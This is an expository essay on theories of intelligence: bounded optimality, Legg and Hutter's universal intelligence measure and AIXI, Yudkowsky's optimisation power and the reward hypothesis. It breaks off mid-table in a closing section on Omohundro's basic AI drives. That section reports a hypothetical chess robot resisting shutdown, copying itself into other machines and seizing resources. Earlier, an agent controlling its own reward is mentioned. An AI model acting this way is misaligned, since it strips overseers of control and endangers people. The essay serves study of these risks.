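Quality rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The agent should stop when another second would add less than the 2 points lost to delay. Quality grows at 10e^(−t/10) points per second, which equals 2 when e^(−t/10) = 0.2, so the best time to stop is t = 10 ln 5, or about 16 seconds.

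| Thinking time (seconds) | Quality | Cost of time | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3 | 10.0 | 29.3 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| 16.1 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 30 | 95.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 |
| 46.1 | 99.0 | 92.1 | 6.9 |

If quality is the percentage chance that the answer is correct, an agent that stops at the best time has a net score of 48 and is wrong one time in five. An agent that waits for 99% gets nearly every answer right, but its net score is about 7. An agent that insisted on 100% would never answer, because quality never reaches 100%.

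The best accuracy to aim for depends on how many points each second of thinking subtracts. If a second subtracted only 0.1 points, the agent should stop at 99%. If it subtracted 10 points or more, any thinking would lose more than it gained. The agent can find the best time without calculus by comparing the gain from the next second with the deduction. If each second subtracts 2 points, for example, it should stop after the sixteenth second, which adds 2.1 points, because the seventeenth adds only 1.9. But the agent needs a fair idea of how accuracy rises with time, and Simon objected that real choosers often don't have one.

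### Russell's four kinds of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that AI researchers might try to give their machines. Chess shows the differences well.

| Property | What the agent does | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Takes the action with the highest expected value at every moment | No program can do this, because it takes time to find the best move |
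| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns the action that was best when it started thinking | The program finds the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, finds the best combination of computation and action | Choosing what to analyse may take longer than the analysis |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the program that scores best among all those its machine can run | Some program has the best expected results on a given computer under tournament rules |

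Russell and Subramanian argued that AI research had aimed at calculative rationality for most of its history. Under the definition John McCarthy proposed in 1958, an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Researchers first wrote a program that would be correct if it had unlimited time, then looked for ways to speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such programs are often a bad starting point for a good fast one, but said they had not proved it.

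### The best program a machine can run

Bounded optimality requires a distinction between what an agent does and the program that makes it do so. A perfectly rational agent is the best of all possible policies, including those that no computer could carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian restrict the choice to programs. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E a class of environments in which each environment e has probability p(e). The value of a program l is its average score over those environments:

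V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × V(l, M, e)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest value:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

Here V(l, M, e) is the score of everything that happens when machine M runs program l in environment e, including while the program is still computing. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose an ideal move in each position but lose its games on time, so under this definition it gets the score for losing.

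A best program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. Eight megabytes of memory hold about 67 million bits, so there are about 2^67,000,000 possible programs, and among the few that play legal chess, at least one has the best expected results. Russell says he wanted a definition of intelligence that necessarily had a solution. But a solution can exist even if no one can find it, and Russell and Subramanian acknowledged that they had not yet found the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer.

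The definition also changes what it means to make a mistake. In Russell's view, when an agent is unable to work out the rational action, one can only ask which program would do best on average, not which action is rational. That program may choose badly in a particular case. Russell and Subramanian compare this with the move in ethics from judging single acts to judging general rules.

Limits can also change which behaviour is best, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Unlimited reasoners who play a fixed number of rounds betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can have a stable pair of strategies in which they mostly cooperate.

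Bounded optimality is a poor measure of how intelligent a machine is. A thermostat running the best program its tiny circuit can hold is bounded-optimal, while a supercomputer running its second-best program is not. The definition is therefore more useful as a design goal than as a way to compare machines. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) consider bounded optimality arguably the best framework available, but note that it is often difficult to attain.

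### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian analyse a mail-sorting machine to show that one can sometimes prove a program bounded-optimal. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin, using one of several recognition procedures, of which the slower ones are more accurate. If the machine knows exactly when it has to act, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, as in the stopping-time example, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that reduction.

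In a sorting office, the next letter may arrive at any moment. Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and that the machine has these procedures:

| Procedure | Running time | Quality | Chance of finishing | Expected value if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| r2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

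Procedure r3 is the most accurate but not the best, because the next letter usually arrives before it finishes. The machine could also run several procedures in turn and act on the best result it has when time runs out. This does not improve the score in this small example, since r1 followed by r2 also scores 0.25, but it helps when there are more procedures to choose from.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 neural networks, which took between 1 and 40 seconds to run. A correct delivery scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The machine could also put a letter in a reject bin, which was better than guessing when its reading was too unreliable. Accuracy followed the same kind of curve as in the stopping-time example, but steeper. When letters arrived at around six a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher per second than the best single network, without extra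 computing power. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable, because a quick network had usually produced some answer before a slower one finished.

These results are proofs about very simple programs, which run ready-made procedures in a fixed order. Nobody has a comparable proof for a program that does the many different things a person does in a day.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

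The best program for a computer may stop being the best after a small change to the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. They borrowed the idea from the theory of algorithms, where people compare how running times grow with problem size and ignore constant factors.

Let kM be a version of machine M that runs k times faster, and let V*(l, M, n, E) be the lowest score that program l gets on M in any environment of complexity n. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n larger than n₀,

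V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

A program passes the test if, for some fixed k, it would do at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments if its own machine were k times faster. It fails if the speed-up it needs keeps growing as environments become more complex. One weakness of the standard is that k can be any number. A program that needed a machine a trillion times faster could pass, and Russell and Subramanian admit that an enormous k would make the result unattractive.

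Under the looser standard, a single program can be asymptotically bounded-optimal even when the machine doesn't know its deadline, provided that it gets a warning when time is up. The program runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then for four, eight and so on. Suppose that the real deadline comes after t seconds. The first program in the series designed for at least t seconds was designed for less than 2t. Because each program is allowed twice as long as the one before, all the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds together. A machine four times as fast would therefore have finished them before the deadline.

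### Wang's definition of intelligence

Russell and Subramanian assume that the designer knows which environments the machine will face and how likely each one is. By contrast, the computer scientist Pei Wang has since the mid-1990s defined intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has a fixed processing capacity, that new tasks can arrive at any time and may be urgent, and that its experience may contain anything, including things its designers never considered.

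Under Wang's definition, a program that sorts lists without error is not intelligent, because it has all the knowledge it needs, takes as long as it needs, and learns nothing. A program that draws a reasonable conclusion from its experience may well be intelligent, even if the conclusion turns out to be wrong. This is close to Turing's view of induction, in which learners cannot avoid mistakes, but Wang makes the shortage of knowledge and time part of the definition of intelligence.

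The definition fits everyday life better than the mail sorter does, since people rarely know the probabilities of the situations they will meet. It is harder to use as a measure, because it gives no score for comparing two programs that both adapt. It also needs some idea of success, because a program can change in response to experience and get worse. Bounded optimality provides a score, but only after somebody has chosen the environments and their probabilities.

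### Beliefs about things not yet computed

Recent mathematics offers a partial answer to Savage's problem about the digits of π. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a method called logical induction, which gives something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats each statement as a stock and sets a price for it every day, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The prices must be such that no trader whose calculations are reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

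This condition resembles the story of the trader and the paintings, but allows for limited computing power. Logical induction requires only that nobody who calculates quickly can exploit the agent forever, whereas the older argument requires that nobody can exploit it at all. An agent can thus give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of one in ten until it has worked the digit out. But the condition concerns only the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theory also covers only what to believe, so an agent still needs a rule for deciding when to stop calculating and act.

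Levine gives another case in which the amount of computation determines what an agent does. Two programs that can read each other's code play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of this program cooperate once k is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If k is too small, they find no proof and betray each other. How large k has to be is an open problem.

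### Human error as a good use of limited resources

Psychologists have used the same ideas to reinterpret human mistakes. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others documented many ways people depart from probability theory and expected utility, which were often taken as signs of irrationality. In an essay for Edge, Tom Griffiths argues that people may have been compared with the wrong standard. A decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. In *Humans*, Griffiths calls his alternative resource rationality and relates it closely to Russell's bounded optimality.

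Griffiths developed this method, resource-rational analysis, with Falk Lieder. The researcher first states the problem that a mental ability solves, then lists the procedures the mind might use and the mental resources each requires. The researcher then works out which procedure best balances accuracy against the use of resources, and compares its behaviour with that of people. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

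Anchoring is a good example. When people estimate a number, they tend to stay too close to the figure they started from. Suppose that someone's first guess is 100 units too low, that the gap shrinks to 100e^(−t/10) after t seconds of adjustment, and that they lose 1 point for each unit of remaining error and 2 points for each second. As in the stopping-time example, the best policy is to stop after about 16 seconds, when the estimate is still 20 units too low. The estimate is biased, but further adjustment would lose more points for time than it would save by reducing the error.

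### Could any behaviour count as optimal?

Russell himself notes that, with enough assumptions, one can show that human mistakes come from a very well-designed program. Critics see this as a fatal weakness, since a theory that can make any behaviour optimal explains nothing. In the stopping-time example, stopping after t seconds is optimal if each second loses 10e^(−t/10) points. A researcher can therefore justify stopping after one second by assuming a penalty of 9 points a second, and stopping after 46 seconds by assuming a penalty of 0.1 points a second. In the extreme case, a machine that can run only one program is bounded-optimal whatever the program does.

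The best reply is to fix the limits first and then change the conditions. Someone who stops after 16 seconds behaves as if each second carried a 2-point penalty. If the researcher then doubles the penalty, the theory predicts that the same person will stop after about 9 seconds, so continuing for 16 would contradict it. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues published two experiments of this kind on anchoring, varying the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for error was higher. This supports the view that people balance accuracy against effort, though a rough rule of thumb could produce the same pattern without being optimal.

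The objection is weaker in engineering. A designer knows the machine's speed and memory in advance, so he or she cannot invent limits afterwards to excuse a bad program. The claim that a program is bounded-optimal is definite as long as it names the machine, the environments and the score.

Philosophers disagree about whether real limits on computation should change the standard of correctness. No person could check all of their beliefs for contradictions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some philosophers have therefore given up complete consistency as a standard for belief, and it treats the question as open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the standard from the advice given to people who fall short of it. For instance, adults and children need different arithmetic lessons, but the rules of arithmetic are the same for both.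 A child with one minute for ten problems may be wise to write 54 for 7 × 8 and move on, even though the answer is wrong.

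## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments, 1995 to 2021

Bounded optimality helps an engineer who already knows the machine and its environments, but it gives no scale for comparing a dog, a chess computer and a chatbot. From the mid-1990s, many AI researchers described intelligence as success at achieving goals. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter expressed this idea as a formula that gives every possible agent a score. The score is an expected value, so an agent can make many mistakes and still score well.

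### From 71 definitions to one

In 1995 the computer scientist David Fogel said that any system could be called intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". John McCarthy later defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in different kinds and degrees. The word "computational" excludes strength and money, which also help people achieve their goals.

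Both definitions are among the 71 that Legg and Hutter (2007) list in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter noticed that in these definitions intelligence is usually a property of an agent interacting with an environment, is related to success at a goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

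The summary fits the AI researchers better than the psychologists. Ten of the 18 AI definitions, including Legg and Hutter's own, mention goals or ends, compared with about five of the 35 from psychology. The list includes Thurstone's 1921 definition, about acting to one's own advantage, but not Thorndike's, about truth. The collection therefore shows that goal achievement was a common idea in AI, but not that everyone thought of intelligence that way. Legg and Hutter accepted that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one.

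Legg and Hutter's definition deliberately leaves out reasoning, memory and planning. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and a machine might achieve goals through abilities that people lack. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they think its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Later proposals for useful AI systems without goals of their own make that view less obvious.

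### Policies, environments and rewards

The formula requires each part of the sentence to be defined precisely. The agent is again a policy, now written π, and the histories it responds to include rewards and its own earlier actions. The environment, written μ, is whatever produces the next observation and reward, with probabilities that may depend on the whole history.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. It earns 50 cents a round on average and is wrong in half the rounds. If each coin landed heads 90% of the time, two heads would come up in 81% of rounds,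 and an intelligent player would notice the pattern and switch to guessing two.

The reward indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every machine understands language, so they conveyed goals through rewards, as a dog trainer does with treats. Every agent in their framework aims only to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

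The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. This total depends on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards.

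### Why simple environments count most

Legg and Hutter define a "wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight.

Even with a finite set of environments, weighting them all equally would give every agent the same average score. For example, a program might try to predict the last of eight binary digits from the first seven. Across all 256 possible sequences, each seven-digit opening is followed once by 0 and once by 1, so every program is right exactly half the time. Hibbard (2008) proved a result of this kind, called a no-free-lunch theorem, for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure.

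Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test may ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and then 58. Someone who answers 58 has made no logical mistake, and 10 is the right answer only if simpler rules are more likely.

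They measure simplicity by description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the number of bits in the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)).

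Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An extremely complex world that gives full reward whatever the agent does is very easy. Legg and Hutter still give it a low weight, because they want to reward agents for expecting the world to be simple.

### The universal intelligence formula

Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum of an agent's weighted results:

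Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

To calculate the sum, one would multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have a very low score because it could only play chess. A simple program that records which action usually brings a reward after each observation would do better, since it would find at least some of the patterns in many environments. A program that also looked two steps ahead would usually score higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom and gets about 0.05 over the first two rounds, while one that climbs and then slides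 gets 0.25.

A high score does not require success on every occasion. In another example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player keeps the note after answering "Yes" and loses it after answering "No". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learnt to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots the player. A player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter still call "Yes" the more intelligent answer, for the same reason that Russell and Norvig's pedestrian was rational to cross the Champs-Élysées.

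### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The highest possible value of Υ belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined in 2000. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from his work on it. AIXI works as follows:

1. It starts by giving each computable environment a probability based on its weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted the observation well become more probable.
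3. It considers every possible course of action, calculates the expected reward over all the environments that remain, and takes the best next action.

AIXI then repeats the last two steps. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because it tries something new whenever the information gained would bring more expected reward than the best familiar action.

AIXI is the best agent on average, but no agent can be the best in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, pressing the left button on the first move brings full reward and pressing the right button means no reward ever again, while in another environment the buttons are reversed. An agent has to press one before it has any evidence, so it will fail completely in one of the two. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, states that other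 agents may earn more than AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the chosen weights.

AIXI also makes mistakes while it learns. Its method of prediction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, can make wrong predictions even about a sequence that follows a fixed rule. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of these mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence. The limit on mistakes therefore grows with the complexity of what has to be learned, even for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Turing likewise expected machines that learn from experience to make mistakes.

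AIXI may settle permanently for a fairly good action and never discover a better one, because trying the alternatives looks too risky. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. But Leike and Hutter note that this agent has to explore even when it calculates that the action will very probably be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can even meet the standard of approaching the best possible average performance by falling into an inescapable trap, where the best available result is very poor and easy to achieve. An agent that must correct every lasting mistake may therefore do worse than one that leaves some uncorrected.

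### A ranking of two agents

A small example with three environments shows how the formula works and where it is vulnerable. The last two columns give each agent's expected reward.

| Environment | Description length | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003 = 0.253, and agent B scores 0.150 + 0.0875 + 0.022 = 0.259. B is slightly more intelligent by this measure because it does much better in two of the environments, though it does worse in the one with the most weight.

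Now suppose a different reference machine can describe the first environment in 1 bit instead of 2, perhaps because its programming language has a built-in command for it. That environment's weight rises to 0.5. Agent A now scores 0.478 and agent B 0.409, so A is clearly ahead, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could depend on the reference machine, but they hoped the effect would be small, partly because of a theorem about description lengths. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. An extra thousand bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits, but the formula for Υ has the description length in the exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's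 weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Suppose that AIXI, built with one reference machine, always begins by pressing the left-hand button. In some environment, that button leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. A second reference machine can be chosen that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible if the reference machine is chosen to suit it.

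A bad reference machine can also make AIXI itself behave badly. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives great weight to an environment where any departure from a certain policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it. Since it never departs from the policy, it never finds out that the punishment is imaginary. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will too, and will do worse than someone tossing a coin.

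These machines are contrived, and the usual reply is to choose a simple, natural one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test on a machine with a very small programming language. Its results were sensible and stayed much the same after minor changes to the language, though they acknowledged that this was only one data point. Hibbard had already proved that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted, and no one has found a convincing restriction. For example, requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't settle which machine should be the standard.

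*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out a related problem. Almost all environments have descriptions longer than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer. The ranking therefore depends on short programs, whose relative lengths are the most sensitive to the choice of language. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This conclusion is hard to avoid, and it means that a value of Υ is meaningful only for a stated machine. It doesn't count against the informal definition, which doesn't specify how much each environment should matter.

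### A measure nobody can compute

No program can calculate K for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that gives a certain result, you would have to know what every shorter program does, including whether it ever finishes, and Turing proved that no machine can always determine whether a program finishes. As a result, nobody can calculate Υ or build AIXI.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. In the same way, a collection of special-purpose programs for number series and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be useless for anything else. Testers can estimate Υ by running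 an agent in a random sample of simulated environments, as Legg and Veness did. They can also replace K with a computable measure that includes a program's running time as well as its length.

Genewein and colleagues use the score more loosely, to put human-level and superhuman AI on one scale. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. In their example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and an ASI reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is at the top of the scale, which no real machine can reach. Because the scale is continuous, they see no need for an exact boundary between AGI and ASI.

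Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally, and their two lower levels depend on comparisons with people at tasks people care about. Υ instead gives most weight to tasks defined by very short programs. Legg and Hutter suspected in 2007 that people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A system could therefore overtake human experts without anyone knowing how much its Υ had risen. The formula supports the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it cannot show how far a particular system has progressed.

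The theory also suggests how the two standards of intelligence might work together. Genewein and colleagues describe the initial training of a large language model, which reduces its errors in predicting text, as a rough approximation of the predicting part of AIXI. The rest of AIXI uses the predictions to choose actions with the highest expected reward, and they consider it an open question how well current AI agents do this. They also point out that AIXI cannot model itself as part of the world, because it models only computable environments and is not computable itself. Recent work extends the theory to agents that can model others like themselves.

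### Should intelligence be measured per unit of resources?

Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection mention limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals, and Wang made insufficient knowledge and resources part of his definition. Legg and Hutter call this addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that it is superfluous if every real agent has limited resources, and wrong because, if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

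Legg and Hutter do not care how an agent works inside, provided that it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They accept that this standard applies even to a machine like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Many people think such a machine would have no intelligence.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but the case for ignoring resources altogether has a gap. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn. An agent that thinks for a century before each move gets the same score as one that makes each of the same moves in a second. Υ rewards agents that learn from few observations, but it leaves out the time and computation an agent uses to think, which were the main concern of Simon,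 Good and Russell.

In the blog post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defined intelligence as an agent's power to achieve its goals in many different areas, divided by the resources it uses. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011) defends the definition with an example. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, that person could achieve many more goals but would be no more intelligent.

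In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and measures this power by the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. A smaller fraction means more power. If only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has shown 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2^10 = 1,024. This measure works for agents with different preferences, unlike a comparison of utilities, whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

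Yudkowsky also wanted to give credit for creative shortcuts. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, he objects to measuring intelligence by chess alone, because in real life a player can win by plucking the opponent's queen off the board. A test that counts errors would count this illegal move as one, though it may be a very efficient way to win under Yudkowsky's definition.

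The measure does not always match how hard a task is. A reader named Toby asked about a program that must print 10 million binary digits in which neighbouring digits never differ. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success shows 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, although a few lines of code are enough. Printing a file that plays as a pleasant song shows fewer bits, because many more strings would do, but it is much harder to program. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program at once. Someone trying strings at random would find it harder than the song. To explain why one result is more impressive than another, he also had to consider how easy it is to find a method that solves the problem.

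Dividing by resources causes more trouble. Yudkowsky compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with random guessing supports his view. Guessing needs about 2^40 attempts, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, and doubling the attempts adds only one bit. If each attempt took one operation, the first mind would be hardly better than guessing, while the second would be better by a factor of about half a trillion.

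The economist Robin Hanson preferred to ask how output changes as one varies each input. Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "a very naive method" and partly "handwaving". He kept the claim that resources must count somehow, because otherwise natural selection, which has had 3.85 billion years, might look as intelligent as human engineers. He was prepared to settle for saying that one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This is less ambitious than a single number, but it survives the objections. It also resembles bounded optimality, which compares programs on the same machine. (François Chollet's later definition counts a different resource, the experience a system needs to learn new skills.)

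### Is reward enough?

Legg and Hutter used reward as a convenient way to represent goals. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind went further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that an agent could acquire every ability associated with intelligence just by learning to maximise reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its food and outwit thieves. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would likewise benefit from perception, memory and even language, since overheard conversation can help it predict the next mess.

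The examples make it plausible that one simple goal can call for many abilities. They don't show that a learner would acquire those abilities in a reasonable time, and Silver and colleagues offered no such guarantee. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that its environment was too simple or its learning method too weak.

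Other critics doubt that a single number can represent every goal. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that people and animals pursue several objectives at once, and that agents should receive a separate reward for each. A designer can combine objectives by adding them with fixed weights, but this implies that enough of one always makes up for a loss of another. Fixed weights therefore cannot represent the goal of an agent that must never give up safety for any gain in speed. Such a goal violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so those who accept the axiom will fault the goal rather than the scalar reward.

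Rewards that depend only on the current situation and action cannot express every goal. Suppose an agent visits two rooms, goes left or right in each, and succeeds if it goes the same way in both. If the rewards for left and right are L₁ and R₁ in the first room and L₂ and R₂ in the second, the two successful policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two unsuccessful ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the two successful policies cannot both earn more than the two unsuccessful ones. David Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, published general results of this kind in 2021.

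The difficulty disappears if the reward may depend on the past. The designer can then reward the agent in the second room for repeating its first choice. Legg and Hutter allow this, since their environments can depend on the whole history.

A more practical worry is that an agent could earn reward without achieving the intended goal. Legg and Hutter concede that if an agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework would become meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They suggest a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues the rewards, but for simplicity they treat it as part of the environment. The formula then counts reward however the agent obtains it, so it measures success at a goal only as well as the reward represents that goal.

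### Adapting motives

One philosophical objection is that success at given goals is not what makes an agent intelligent. Guan, in the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, gives the example of an investor in a vegetative state who makes a fortune as house prices rise. The investment serves the investor's ends very well but shows no intelligence. In another example, a pupil finds the longest side of a right-angled triangle by drawing the triangle and measuring the side, then later learns Pythagoras's theorem and applies it by routine. The theorem gives more accurate answers, but Guan sees more intelligence in the drawing.

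In Guan's alternative account, a motivation produces an action together with an expectation of what the action will be. An agent is intelligent if it can add or adjust motivations when the action and the expectation do not match. For example, a singer who tries to sing the note C may produce a B instead. The singer can first change the expectation, recognising the sound as a B, then try a higher pitch until it matches C, and finally practise both notes. This gives the singer two working motivations, which is more than correcting one failure.

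Legg and Hutter have a good answer to the example of the investor, who succeeds in one environment and would fail in almost all others. Peter's drawing is harder to dismiss. But an agent that can invent a method when it has none will also do well in more environments, so an agent with the ability Guan admires would usually score higher on Υ.

Guan's account also has a measurement problem. An agent could make its expectations match its actions by expecting and doing nothing. Guan recognises that such an agent would be like a stone, and therefore requires that an agent be able to increase the number and proportion of its motivations that work. But someone then has to decide which motivations count and how much, just as someone has to choose the weights in Υ. The singer's practice also looks like progress partly because the singer wanted to reach C, so the account may still depend on goals.

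The remaining disagreement is about machines that succeed without adapting. Legg and Hutter would call Block's gigantic table highly intelligent if it covered enough environments, but Guan would not, because the table could not change when its answers were wrong.

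## The argument that goal-achieving machines are dangerous, from 2008

If intelligence is skill at achieving goals, a machine can be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal that is pointless or harmful. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 I. J. Good described a machine that would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and could therefore build even better ones. He called it the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. From 2008 several writers argued that such a machine might not be docile, even if its goal sounded harmless.

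### The chess robot and its drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can behave in harmful ways. His example is a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he expected it to resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot would do this without any programmer asking for it, because it can't win games while switched off and would win more with more computers.

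Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The second column below gives illustrative examples.

| Drive | In the chess robot |
|---|---|
| To improve itself | It rewrites its program to find better moves |
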